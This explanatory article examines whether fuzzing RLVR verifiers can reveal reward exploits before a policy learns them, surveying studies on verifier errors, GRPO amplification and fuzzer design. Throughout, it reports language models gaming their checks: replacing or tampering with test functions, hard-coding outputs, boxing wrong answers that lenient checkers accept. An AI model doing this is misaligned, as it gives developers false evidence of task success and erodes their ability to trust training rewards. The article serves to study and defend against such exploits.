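# Can fuzzing find reward exploits before a policy discovers them?

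## What are verifiers, reward exploits and fuzzers?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model by scoring each response with an automatic check and making high-scoring responses more likely. The program or model that does the checking is the verifier. A reward exploit is a response, or a course of action, that earns the reward without doing the task. Fuzzing is an older technique from software engineering in which a program called a fuzzer generates many inputs, usually by altering earlier ones, runs the target software on them, and keeps those that make it behave in a new or faulty way. Most verifiers are ordinary software, so a developer can fuzz one before training starts and look for wrong responses that it would reward.

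### Training against a checker

The term RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for the final stages of training a language model. Until then, the usual approach was to train a second model on human preferences and use its score as the reward. *Tulu 3* replaced that score with a function that gives a fixed reward when a response is verifiably correct and zero otherwise. Its training set had about 30,000 prompts, half of them math problems with known answers and half instructions with constraints that a short program could check. The method spread after the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 came out in 2025. According to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, most open reasoning models now rely on it.

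In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The prompt asks the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box. The model being trained, called the policy in reinforcement learning, defines a probability distribution over responses, so the same prompt can produce different responses. One response works through the sum and boxes 79.637. Another writes a short Python program, makes up its output and boxes −33.054. The checker compares each boxed answer with the stored one and returns 1 for the first response and 0 for the second. An update to the model's parameters then makes responses like the first more likely and responses like the second less likely. With a checker that made no mistakes, 500 such updates raised the models' accuracy from about 20% to about 90%.

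The checker is the only part of the cycle that tests whether the sum is right. If it had returned 1 for −33.054, the same update would have made the policy more likely to invent program output.

### Kinds of verifier

The checker in that example is an answer matcher. It extracts the final answer, puts it into a standard form and tests whether it equals a reference answer, using string comparison, a numerical tolerance or symbolic algebra. Matchers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, since a plain string comparison treats 1/2 and 0.5 as different. Gupta and Joshi report that, on mathematics, at least 99% of the answers rule-based matchers accept are correct, but the matchers reject between 7% and 14% of correct answers on average.

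A schema check applies to structured output, such as the tool calls that language models use to operate other software. A tool call is a short message that names a tool and supplies its arguments. The schema check confirms that the required fields are present and have the right types, but it doesn't check whether the values are correct. For example, a request to schedule a meeting can pass the check with the wrong day.

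For code, the verifier is usually a set of unit tests, which run the submitted program on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with expected ones. A test suite samples only a few of the inputs a program might receive, so it is more likely to accept an incorrect program than to reject a correct one. When researchers expanded the tests of HumanEval, a standard collection of programming problems, 80-fold, the measured success rates of some models fell by 19% to 29%. Proof checkers such as Lean's are far stricter, but they certify only that a proof establishes a formal statement, not that the statement captures the problem someone meant to pose.

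When no program can check a response, as with medical advice or essays, developers use a language-model judge, which reads the response, often alongside a reference answer or a list of criteria, and returns a verdict. Judges tend to err towards accepting. One judge that Gupta and Joshi cite accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers on a set of mathematics problems and rejected 16.2% of the right ones. But a specialised reward model in their survey accepted only 2% of wrong responses and rejected 39% of correct ones. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of a verifier's errors depends more on what it checks and who built it than on which family it belongs to.

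### False positives, false negatives and optimisation

*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) uses a simple notation for these errors. For a response *c*, let *A*(*c*) be 1 if the verifier accepts it and *T*(*c*) be 1 if it is correct, with each being 0 otherwise. A false positive has *A*(*c*) = 1 and *T*(*c*) = 0, and a false negative has *A*(*c*) = 0 and *T*(*c*) = 1. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong responses that the verifier accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of correct responses that it rejects.

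*T* depends on the aim of training, so someone has to settle what the task is before counting the verifier's errors. For example, a right answer reached through faulty steps counts as correct if the aim is a correct final number, but is a false positive if the aim is sound reasoning.

Both kinds of error corrupt the reward, and if they struck at random neither would be especially alarming. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, modelled a verifier whose errors are coin flips and found that the direction of learning depends on one quantity,

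*J* = (share of correct responses accepted) − (share of wrong responses accepted).

A verifier that accepts 80% of correct responses and 30% of wrong ones has *J* = 0.5. As long as *J* is above zero, the model predicts that training reaches the same final accuracy as with a perfect verifier, but takes longer. At zero it predicts no systematic learning, and below zero it predicts that the policy gets worse. In experiments on Python problems, the direction of learning also changed at zero. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, picked prompts at random and inverted the test results for the whole group of responses to each. At inversion rates of up to 20%, the average score of an 8-billion-parameter model stayed within one percentage point of its score when trained on clean rewards, though the confidence intervals include larger losses.

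Gupta and Joshi go further, claiming that a random false positive does more harm than a random false negative. Their evidence is thin. They rely on runs by Rad and colleagues at *J* = 0.3, which ended at 14.6 when false positives predominated and 16.0 when false negatives did, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards. Plesner and colleagues also tried unequal error rates, but concluded that their design could not show whether either type of error is worse in general.

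The better reason to worry about false positives is that real verifiers err on particular kinds of responses rather than at random, and a policy can learn to produce those kinds more or less often. Egashira and colleagues built such errors into their arithmetic checker. False negatives did limited damage even in an extreme case, where the checker rejected every answer written in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other padded its responses with repeated English words that confused the language detector. Both then kept improving at arithmetic, because only correct sums still earned reward.

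False positives break that last condition. When the checker rewarded any response containing the word "python", the policy drifted towards the Python-like code with made-up output that produced −33.054 above, rather than just adding the word to sound reasoning. Accuracy ended at 0.6%, against 85.6% with a clean checker. When the rewarded word was "Certainly", the policy opened with it and still did mostly correct calculations, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The error rate measured at the start was a poor predictor of such outcomes. In two other conditions, the checker accepted answers close to the true value, either on both sides of it or on only one. The one-sided checker accepted strictly fewer wrong answers, but training against it gave worse results.

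These were planted errors in a toy task, and natural ones may interact in ways the experiment could not show. But the mechanism is not specific to arithmetic. Training encourages the policy to find another correct response when the verifier rejects a correct one, but reinforces the mistake when the verifier accepts a wrong one.

### What fuzzers were built to find

Fuzzing began as a way to find programs that crash or hang on random input. UW-Madison's project page, *Fuzz Testing of Application Reliability*, traces it to an assignment that Barton Miller set his graduate operating-systems class in 1988. The idea came from a stormy night when noise on a dial-up line put stray characters into one researcher's commands and crashed ordinary Unix programs. In *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) deliberately fed random characters to 88 utilities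 on seven versions of Unix. On most versions, between a quarter and a third of the programs they tried crashed or hung. Miller, Zhang and Heymann (2020) repeated the method three decades later in *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing*, and 9 of 74 utilities still failed on Linux, 15 of 78 on FreeBSD and 12 of 76 on MacOS.

Later "grey-box" fuzzers, described in the 2018 survey *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing*, collect some information about each run, such as which parts of the code it executed, and use it to choose what to try next. The best known, American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), came out in 2013 and has found hundreds of significant bugs in widely used software such as Firefox and OpenSSL. Google has run fuzzers continuously on open-source projects since 2016.

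Throughout, fuzzers typically looked for crashes, hangs and memory errors, such as writing past the end of a buffer. A memory error does not always stop a program, so engineers often compile the target with sanitizers, extra checks that force a crash when one occurs. This saves testers a lot of work, because they don't need to know what a spreadsheet program should do with 10,000 random bytes, only that it should not crash. But this test misses wrong output. The 1989 study explicitly counted any program that terminated normally as passing, whatever it had printed.

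### The oracle problem

When a verifier rewards a wrong response, it reads the response, runs its comparison, returns 1 and terminates normally, just as it does for a correct one. A fuzzer therefore has no crash to detect, and the log of the run shows no sign of a problem.

In software testing, an oracle is the part of a test that judges whether an output is correct, and the oracle problem is the difficulty of obtaining a reliable one. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) illustrates the problem with a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. The function returns "false" for 1900. To judge that result, the oracle must already have the rule that century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400. Suppose a verifier rewards a policy for writing this function if it passes unit tests for 2000, 2023 and 2024. A program that treats every fourth year as a leap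 year would pass all three tests and earn the reward. A fuzzer could submit this program to the verifier and still fail to report a problem unless it had an independent source of the correct answer for 1900.

Partial remedies include stating a condition that every output must satisfy, comparing related runs of one program, and differential testing, which runs two implementations on the same input and examines where they disagree. According to Mughal and Bilal, how much to trust each one depends on where its standard of correctness comes from. An independently developed reference program provides stronger evidence than agreement among several programs written by the same language model, since the model may have made the same mistake in each.

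The problem is worse for verifiers than for most software, because a verifier is already a substitute for an oracle. If a complete test of correctness were practical to run at scale, developers would train against it directly. An audit can use more thorough checks than training can. Training may need a verdict on hundreds of thousands of responses, while an auditor can use an expert or a slow, resource-intensive second check on the few hundred that look suspicious.

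### Errors, exploits and learned exploits

In discussions of reward hacking, the general name for earning reward by unintended means, it is easy to confuse an error in the verifier, an exploit of that error, and a policy that has learned the exploit. If a checker accepts any answer within 10% of the true sum, the tolerance is an error in the verifier, whether or not any response ever takes advantage of it. An exploit is a response that does. For example, rounding each number in the sum above to the nearest ten gives 330 − 990 + 740 = 80, which is wrong but earns the reward. A policy has learned the exploit only when training has made such responses a regular part of its output. Egashira and colleagues observed this last stage with a tolerance of this kind. By about step 50, the checker was accepting nearly every wrong answer the policy gave, and improvement stalled.

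Policies do not always learn to exploit a verifier's errors. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined policies trained on short Python problems whose original test suites accepted some wrong programs. The policies were rewarded for such programs during training, but in two of the model families the share of rewarded wrong programs stayed flat, so those policies did not learn to write more of them. Gupta and Joshi, summarising the same experiment, report that the training reward was inflated by 8.37 points and that accuracy on held-out problems changed by 0.20.

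What a policy already produces partly explains such differences. Training of this kind reweights responses that the policy samples. In the model of Rad and colleagues, a type of response that starts with zero probability stays there, however large its reward would be. Egashira and colleagues found that when a rewarded phrase was rare but not absent at the start and tended to accompany wrong answers, it usually became rarer and did not harm training. A reachable exploit is one that the policy would produce often enough to encounter during training, and only a reachable exploit can become a learned exploit.

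Training therefore also searches the verifier, whether or not its designers intend this. The policy samples responses, the verifier accepts some, and the accepted ones influence what the policy samples next. A fuzzer submits responses to the same verifier but generates them by other means, and it can do so weeks earlier, with an oracle to flag the responses that the verifier wrongly accepts. It is an empirical question whether the fuzzer finds the reachable exploits before the policy does. The fuzzer may never generate them, or may generate them without an oracle that can detect the error, and finding many exploits that no policy would produce doesn't make up for missing them.

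## How does a fuzzer's search differ from a policy's?

A fuzzer and a policy can submit responses to the same verifier, but they produce those responses so differently that an exploit that is easy for one to find may be almost impossible for the other. How soon either finds an exploit depends largely on the probability that a single try contains it and on the number of tries. For a policy, that probability changes as training reinforces what the policy finds.

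### The fuzzing loop

AFL++, a successor to AFL, is a typical coverage-guided fuzzer, a grey-box fuzzer that builds on inputs that reach new code. AFL++'s *The afl-fuzz approach* describes the loop. The user supplies starting inputs, called seeds, which the fuzzer puts in a queue. The fuzzer takes an input from the queue, trims it to the smallest size that leaves the program's behaviour unchanged, makes many altered copies, called mutants, and runs the program on each. If a mutant makes the program jump between two parts of its code in a way that no earlier input did, the fuzzer adds it to the queue. It then moves on to the next input. The fuzzer saves inputs that crash or hang the program in separate folders for a person to inspect.

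The fuzzer gives small, fast inputs in its queue more turns. According to *AFL*, a textbook chapter on the program, an input's priority depends roughly on its size multiplied by its running time. The mutations are crude. AFL++ flips bits, adds small integers, overwrites bytes with values that often cause trouble (zero, the largest integer a field can hold), inserts words from a dictionary if the user provides one, and splices two inputs together. Apart from the dictionary, none of this requires knowledge of the input's format.

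To fuzz a verifier, a developer submits mutated responses and measures coverage of the verifier's code. For the arithmetic checker described earlier, the seed could be the correct response, which boxes 79.637. One mutant changes a digit, and the checker returns 0. The fuzzer discards later mutants with other wrong numbers because they execute the same code. Another mutant duplicates the box, which may run new code that decides which of several answers to read. If it does, the fuzzer adds that mutant to the queue and mutates it further, which may produce a response that boxes both the right number and a wrong one. If the checker accepts such a response, the oracle must check whether it is a false positive.

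Intermediate finds matter because, according to AFL's documentation, blind random mutation is very unlikely to reach certain parts of a program. Suppose an input has to pass three checks in turn, and a mutation satisfies any one of them once in a thousand tries. Blind mutation needs about a billion tries to satisfy all three at once, while a fuzzer that saves its progress after each check needs about 3,000. This reduction depends on each check having its own branch that the fuzzer can detect. A verifier that makes a single numerical comparison has no such intermediate steps, which is one of the limits of coverage feedback.

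### The GRPO step

Most of the training experiments discussed here use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the method behind DeepSeek-R1. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, writes it as a short loop. For each prompt in a batch, the current policy samples a group of *G* responses (also called rollouts), and the verifier gives each one a reward *r*. The algorithm then standardises the rewards within the group:

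*A* = (*r* − *μ*) / *σ*,

where *μ* is the group's mean reward and *σ* its standard deviation. The result, *A*, is the response's advantage. The update changes the model's parameters so that responses with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Most versions also limit how far one update can move the policy, and add a penalty for drifting away from a fixed reference model.

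If one response in a group of eight earns a reward of 1 and the other seven earn 0, the mean reward is 1/8. The standard deviation is √7/8, or about 0.33, using the group size as the divisor, as in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026). The single success gets an advantage of √7, or about 2.65, and each failure gets about −0.38. If seven of the eight had succeeded, each success would have got only 0.38. Mroueh shows that when a share *s* of responses earns the reward, the advantage of a success is √((1 − *s*)/*s*), so rare successes get the strongest reinforcement.

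The calculation uses only the responses' rewards. If the one success in eight is an exploit, it gets the same advantage of 2.65 as a correct solution would. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every advantage is zero, and the group affects the update only through any penalty term. If a policy has never produced an exploit, a reward of only 0 or 1 doesn't indicate how close its attempts came.

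### How the two compare

| | Coverage-guided fuzzer | Policy under GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Starting distribution | Mutations of the seeds | Whatever earlier training made the model likely to write |
| Feedback | New code executed, whatever the verdict | Reward, whatever code produced it |
| Cost of a try | One run of the verifier | Writing a response, running the verifier and a share of the update |
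| Memory | A queue of saved inputs | The model's parameters |
| What it keeps | Each input that reached new code | A tendency towards rewarded responses |

A fuzzer can use far less compute per try than a policy. AFL++ should ideally run its target more than 500 times a second, and at that rate a million tries take about 33 minutes. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports 325 reinforcement-learning runs of models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The runs generated more than 19.3 million responses and took about 9,000 hours of GPU time, or roughly 1.7 seconds per response, including updates. Larger models need far more GPU time. But a fuzzer is only as fast as its target. If a verifier has to start a fresh sandbox and run a test suite, each try might take two seconds. A million tries would then take 23 days on one processor, or a little under six hours on a hundred.

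A fuzzer's queue can hold fifty different exploits of the same verifier at once. AFL++'s *Technical Details* explains that new finds supplement the old ones and don't automatically replace them, which lets the fuzzer explore features of the input format that could never occur together in one file. A policy can't accumulate finds this way because its probabilities for a given prompt have to sum to one. When one exploit comes to fill most of its responses, the others become rare and training stops exploring them.

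### The chance of a first hit

If each try contains an exploit with probability *p*, independently of the others, all *N* tries miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ. The chance of at least one hit is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

For small *p* this is close to 1 − e^(−*pN*), so the outcome depends on the product *pN*.

If a policy produces an exploit once in 100,000 responses (*p* = 10⁻⁵), a developer who checks a few thousand responses before training will probably see nothing wrong. But a training run with 512 rollouts per step for 400 steps makes 204,800 tries, and has an 87% chance of hitting the exploit at least once. If a fuzzer's mutations reach the same exploit with *p* = 10⁻⁷, its chance is only 9.5% in a million tries, almost five times as many as the policy makes. A generator designed to produce well-formed responses might raise *p* to 10⁻⁵, and a search of a million tries would then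 miss the exploit only about once in 22,000 searches. Raising *p* a hundredfold improves the fuzzer's chance about as much as running a hundred times as many tries, and may well cost less.

These numbers are invented, and the tries are not really independent. A fuzzer's *p* rises as its queue gets closer to the exploit, while a policy's *p* can rise or fall before it has earned any reward from the exploit. At least one measured starting rate is available for comparison. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B on programming problems in an environment where a submitted program could replace the function meant to test it. In an earlier version of this environment, the model did this, or tried to, in 0.09% of its responses before any reinforcement learning.

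That is 90 times the rate in the worked example. With 256 responses per step, about one step in five would contain such an attempt, and there would be a 99% chance of at least one in the first 20 steps. Some attempts earn nothing, so the first rewarded one may come a little later. Yet the policy took 80 to 100 steps to start exploiting the loophole regularly. Most of that time probably went into amplifying the exploit rather than finding it.

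The chance of finding a loophole also depends on how many tasks share it. The replaceable test function was present in every problem, so every rollout was a chance to find it. An error in the tests for a single problem is much harder to find, because only rollouts on that problem can expose it. If 204,800 rollouts are spread evenly over 1,000 problems, each problem gets about 205, and an exploit that works on only one of them, with *p* = 10⁻⁵ there, has a 0.2% chance of turning up.

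Whether an exploit is reachable therefore depends on the policy and the training budget as well as the exploit itself. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) held the verifier fixed and varied the policy. Models received an arithmetic puzzle in one file and its test in another, and could earn the reward by solving the puzzle or by tampering with either file. Only two of eight models learned to tamper under reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then took models that had not and fine-tuned them before reinforcement learning, using about 15,600 solutions written by a stronger model, about 1.2% of which involved cheating. With this preparation, the hacking rates of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B peaked at between 80% and 90% during reinforcement learning, but Llama-3.1-8B's stayed near zero.

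Fewer than 200 cheating examples in the data made a loophole reachable, even though the verifier had not changed. The examples got in because an ordinary filter kept every solution that passed the test. An audit done before training to measure what a policy is likely to do goes out of date whenever someone changes the data that policy learned from.

### From a hit to a habit

After the first hit comes amplification. A simple model of the update multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that grows with its reward and then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one:

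new probability ∝ old probability × exp(*η* × reward),

where *η* (eta) sets the strength of the update. Mroueh derives a formula of this shape for GRPO without the limit on update size. In that version the starting probability is the reference model's, and the exponent contains the advantage in place of the raw reward. The formula describes an ideal update over all possible responses. An actual run can reinforce an exploit directly only when it samples one.

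Under this model, when exp(*η*) = 2, each update doubles the odds of a response that earns 1 against responses that earn 0. If all the policy's other responses earn 0, ten updates raise an exploit's probability from 0.1% to 51%. Starting from 10⁻⁵, the exploit needs about 17 updates to pass 50%. An exploit that is a hundred times rarer therefore needs fewer than seven extra updates, so rarity delays amplification much less than it delays the first hit.

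An exploit's share of responses barely grows, however, on a task that honest attempts already pass. Suppose 90% of responses are correct, 0.1% are exploits and 9.9% fail. The same ten updates multiply the shares of correct responses and exploits by the same factor, because both earn the same reward. The failures nearly disappear, and the exploit ends at 0.11%. GRPO's standardisation has a similar effect. In a group of eight with seven correct solutions and one exploit, every response has an advantage of zero.

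Wong and colleagues tested how problem difficulty affects reward hacking. They trained ten runs on a hard set of problems, where the model's starting performance was 20%, and ten on an easier set of the same size, where it was 49%. Without a monitor to catch the hacking, all ten runs on the hard set learned to replace the test function, compared with six of ten on the easier set. With only ten runs per set, the size of that gap is uncertain, but hacking also began about 70 steps later on the easier set, a statistically significant difference. Doubling the length of the easier runs changed little, so the easier problems did more than delay the hacking.

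Easy tasks don't fully protect against exploits. The same parameters produce the responses to every prompt, so a habit rewarded on hard problems can spread to problems the model could have solved. By the end of training in the earlier version of that environment, the policy replaced the test function, or tried to, in about 93% of its responses. In 14% of responses, it did so while also giving a correct solution.

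### Reward hacking as a matter of training dynamics

Prime Intellect, a company that provides infrastructure for training models, argues in *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) that reward hacking, which people usually treat as a fault in the reward, is also a problem of training dynamics. In its experiments, a 1-billion-parameter model wrote short texts under explicit constraints, such as using no commas, and received a hidden bonus if the text contained a particular word. Prime Intellect varied the difficulty of the visible task while keeping the reward function almost the same.

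When the visible task was so strict that the model almost never satisfied it, the word "silver", which earned a hidden bonus, appeared in half of the responses after 38 steps. When the model could improve gradually at the task, this took 58 or 77 steps, depending on the number of constraints. Prime Intellect's explanation is that the hidden bonus has less influence on the update while the policy can still earn more reward by getting better at the task. In one variant, the researchers banned the letter "v", which made the visible task conflict with the word "silver". Hacking still increased, apparently because the ban had made the honest task harder. A developer who tightens one check could similarly speed up an exploit of another.

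Very easy tasks also led to faster hacking, at 47 and 51 steps. This seems to contradict Wong and colleagues, probably because the two rewards are structured differently. In the programming environment, an exploit earns the same reward as a correct solution and can only replace it. The hidden word earns a bonus on top of the visible score, so a response that does the task and includes the word earns more than one that only does the task. Once every response satisfies the constraints, only the word separates higher rewards from lower ones, so honest success gives much less protection against this kind of exploit than against one that replaces the solution.

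Prime Intellect also claims that there is no safe level of rarity. In a separate test, the model wrote stories about an ancient forest, and each run rewarded one word. "Midnight", which started in 1.56% of stories, reached half of them in 18 steps. "Copper", which started at 0.31%, took 45 steps, and "Tuesday", which started at 0.16%, was at 47.7% after 100. These results fit the amplification model, but they can't support a claim about every non-zero probability. The lowest starting rate is a rough estimate, since it is what a single occurrence in 640 stories would give. It is also about 160 times higher than 10⁻⁵. A word that rare would have only a 12% chance of appearing even once in a run of 100 steps with 128 responses each, so a rare exploit can go undiscovered for the length of an ordinary run.

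The starting rate is also not enough to predict when hacking takes over. In Deng and colleagues' runs, a policy with a higher initial hacking rate sometimes took longer to reach the point where half of its responses were hacks. Policies tended to reach that point sooner with more rollouts per prompt, as the formula for a first hit would suggest. They also reached it sooner when easy problems came first than under many other orderings, perhaps because this grouped the hard problems at the end, where hacks had little competition from honest solutions. In a second environment, a program could earn the reward by passing only the visible example tests. Plainly hard-coded answers took over there, although they were much rarer at the start than general but incorrect programs, which were relatively common.

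SimHack is a simulator that learns these dynamics from a few small runs. Fitted to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model, it predicted the typical onset of hacking in the 4-billion-parameter model with an average error of 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for predictions based on five real runs of the larger model. Deng and colleagues then used it to choose four orderings of the training problems, which delayed hacking by 96.6% on average relative to four simpler orderings. But SimHack needs example runs in which the hack occurs and a detector that recognises it. It can therefore forecast how quickly a known exploit will spread, but it won't reveal an unknown one, as a fuzzer would have to.

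### What each search misses

The replaceable test function is an exploit that a policy can reach easily and a simple fuzzer can't. The exploit requires a program to define a function with a particular nine-character name. Random printable characters would spell that name about once in 6 × 10¹⁷ tries, and the rest of the function would still have to be valid Python. Qwen3-4B had the name in its prompt and had been trained on a lot of code that defines test functions, and about one in a thousand of its responses attempted the exploit. Giving the fuzzer a dictionary of names from the prompt, or a Python grammar, would remove most of its disadvantage. But a developer would have to think of doing this, and one who knows which names matter is already partway to finding the exploit.

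A fuzzer is better than a policy at finding exploits that depend on strange inputs. It readily produces malformed numbers, unusual Unicode characters and extreme values, which a policy trained on ordinary text seldom writes. Searches against language-model judges also find strings that no policy would plausibly sample. These exploits reveal real errors in the verifier that are usually worth fixing, because the next policy may produce different outputs, but they are poor predictors of what the current policy will learn.

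Training runs also reveal only some of the available exploits. Khalifa and colleagues examined two models most closely. The one that had seen cheating examples hacked almost exclusively by disabling the check in the test file. The one trained by reinforcement alone never touched the test file and instead changed the puzzle's target to a number it could reach. Both loopholes were open to both models, so a developer who watched either run and fixed the exploit it revealed would have left the other exploit in place.

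The most direct way to look for reachable exploits is to sample the policy itself before training and give an oracle the responses that the verifier accepts. Deng and colleagues sampled 1,024 responses to each of 992 problems before training, about a million in all, to measure how often their models already hacked. A sample that large would almost certainly contain an exploit with *p* = 10⁻⁵. Sampling doesn't update the policy, and any exploit it finds is one that this policy produces. Experiments on audits could test whether training mostly selects among errors that such a sample would already show. However, a million samples from a large model take a lot of compute, and they may not include an exploit that becomes likely only after some training.

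A fuzzer can also use the policy's responses as seeds, so that its mutations start close to what the policy writes. When the fuzzer finds an exploit, a developer could then compute the probability that the policy would write that exact response. This number would understate the chance of the policy using the exploit, often by many orders of magnitude, because many differently worded responses can carry out the same exploit.

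### Searches that combine the two

Some systems train the generator by reinforcement learning, so that it produces more of what has already worked, as a policy does. *FuzzingRL* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) applied this to models that answer questions about images. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote questions for a 32-billion-parameter target to answer. It was guided by a grid of 24 abilities to test and eight ways of making a question harder. Questions the target got wrong became positive examples for the next round of training. Over four rounds, the target's accuracy on the generated questions fell from 86.58% to 65.53%.

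The target was a model and the failures were wrong answers, but the same loop would apply to a verifier. The generator would earn a reward for each response that the verifier accepts and an oracle rejects. Training would therefore need an oracle's verdict on every accepted response, and the developer relied on a verifier because those verdicts are expensive. Xu and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge the target's answers when it was confident and people when it was not. Even on the confident cases, GPT-4o agreed with human annotators only 88% of the time, so a generator trained for long enough might learn to exploit the judge instead of the target.

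Reinforcement also narrows the search. The generator kept getting better at fooling its own target, but its success against three other models peaked at around the fourth round and then levelled off or fell. This specialisation would do no harm if the target were a verifier, because no other target would matter. The greater risk is that the generator, like a policy, keeps producing one high-reward exploit and stops finding others. A developer could fix each exploit as it appears and restart the search, or reward the generator only for exploits unlike the earlier ones.

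AlphaEvolve, Google's system for improving programs by evolutionary search, combines the two in another way. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores the results, and the better programs become the starting points for further changes. Like a fuzzer, it keeps a collection of its finds, but its proposals come from a language model and it selects them by score. Such a search can go wrong without any training of the model. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, part of the system's documentation, warns that AlphaEvolve may find inputs that make the evaluator return artificially high scores, for instance through floating-point edge cases or leaked test data. It may also focus on one part of a combined score and neglect the rest, or break a constraint because the gain exceeds the penalty.

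Google Cloud recommends hiding the scoring code from the language model, running each evolved function twice to confirm that it gives the same output, and treating a run that finishes in microseconds as a sign of a hard-coded answer. It also advises users to validate the winning programs on held-out data after the experiment. This validation is an oracle in the sense used here, and it is practical because only a few programs need to be checked.

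## What has fuzzing found in rule-based and test-based verifiers?

A developer can fuzz a verifier that runs code by varying either the responses or the test inputs. Suppose the task is to write a function that sorts a list, and the verifier runs each submitted program on a few lists. The developer can submit wrong programs, empty programs and programs that merely print the expected output, to see whether the verifier accepts any of them. This tests how the verifier parses and grades responses. The developer can also take one wrong program and run it on other lists, looking for one on which it fails. Such a list is a test that the verifier should have contained. Answer matchers and schema checks don't run the response, so a developer can fuzz them only by varying the responses.

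### Fuzzing the responses

Ray fuzzed three small verifiers: one for arithmetic answers, one for tool calls written in JSON (a text format for structured data), and one for short Python functions. Ray first defined seed tasks, each with a prompt and a correct answer. A fuzzer mutated the seeds into new responses, category by category, and labeled each response right or wrong. Two versions of the verifier then judged every response, a loose one with deliberate bugs and a strict one without them. The program saved each verdict, and Ray computed every statistic from these records. Comparing the two verdicts is a form of differential testing. A response is a candidate exploit if the loose verifier accepts it and the strict one rejects it.

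The bugs are mistakes that a hurried programmer might make. The loose math verifier takes the first number it finds as the answer, so it accepts a response that mentions the correct number first and then gives a wrong final answer. The loose JSON verifier checks that the required fields are present but ignores the tool's name and the fields' values. The loose code verifier runs only the visible tests and also accepts a program that prints the expected text instead of returning the right value.

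Over ten random seeds, the loose verifiers accepted an average of 83.2% of the wrong math responses, 86.9% of the wrong tool calls and 55.7% of the wrong programs, while the strict verifiers accepted none. Ray also repaired the loose verifiers one check at a time, which shows how much each repair contributed.

| Verifier | Wrong responses | Accepted before repair | Accepted after each successive repair |
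|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 120 | 100 | 28 after requiring a marked final answer; 28 after rejecting contradictory answers; 0 after tightening the numerical comparison |
| JSON tool calls | 500 | 437 | 374 after checking the tool's name; 187 after checking the values; 124 after rejecting extra fields; 62 after rejecting duplicate fields; 0 after requiring an exact JSON object |
| Code | 100 | 55 | 26 after ignoring printed output; 0 after adding hidden tests |

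The order of the repairs affects these counts. Rejecting contradictory answers did not reduce the math total, perhaps because the previous repair had already fixed those cases.

### What planted bugs can show

The false-positive rates depend on the mix of mutations as well as on the verifier. The JSON fuzzer has eight mutation categories, and each drop in the table's JSON counts is either about 62 cases (one eighth of the 500) or about three times that. Most likely, each category supplied about the same number of cases, seven of the eight got past the loose verifier, and each repair blocked whole categories. If Ray had added two categories that the loose verifier handled correctly, the reported rate would have been about 70%, with no change to the verifier.

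The experiment's design almost guaranteed the strict verifiers' false-positive rate of zero. Ray chose the bugs, wrote mutations to trigger them and gave the strict verifier a check against each. For example, the fuzzer duplicates a field, and the strict verifier looks for duplicate fields. A false positive would mainly have meant that Ray had written one of those checks incorrectly. The result therefore confirms that the checks work on the cases Ray had in mind, but it is little evidence about errors Ray did not anticipate. The JSON and code workloads also contained no correct responses, so a verifier that rejected everything would have scored as well as the strict ones.

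Two verifiers built on the same author's idea of the task are also likely to share some errors, which comparing them can't reveal. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark where models are supposed to infer a general rule from examples, but the checker tests only the labels the rule assigns. Models trained with such rewards listed the labels one by one instead of finding a rule, and one model did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks. Pairing that checker with a stricter parser would not have exposed the problem, because both would have accepted a list of correct labels.

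One of Ray's searches, which had access only to the reward, found an exploit within two queries in 94 of 100 trials on the math verifier and 98 of 100 on the JSON verifier. By the formula for a first hit, a 94% chance of success in two tries implies about a 76% chance on each try. The search drew from a prepared pool of response templates, most of which must have been exploits. An untrained policy can start with a far lower exploit rate, as Qwen3-4B did with the replaceable test function.

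Two simple optimisers also drew on prepared templates. One kept and mutated the templates that scored well, and the other adjusted a single number per template using a basic form of reinforcement learning. Against the loose math verifier, the first reached an average reward of 0.967, while the strict verifier accepted only 15.4% of its responses. When the strict verifier supplied the reward, reward and correctness necessarily matched because the same verdict served as both. These runs illustrate how a reward amplifies an exploit already in the template pool, but they don't test whether a language model would produce one.

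Ray acknowledges that the bugs were planted, that the fuzzers used fixed templates and that no language model was trained. The study still shows that the procedure takes little compute, since it ran on a local machine without a GPU, and that the saved cases can guide repairs. Ray's only evidence on whether the procedure finds bugs that nobody planted comes from replaying some of the cases against existing software.

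### Checkers that people use

For the replay, Ray gave 60 wrong and 40 right math responses to Hugging Face's *Math-Verify*, an open-source checker for mathematical answers. Math-Verify accepted all 40 right responses and 10 of the 60 wrong ones. In each of those 10, the correct value appeared in the text, but the response never marked it as the final answer.

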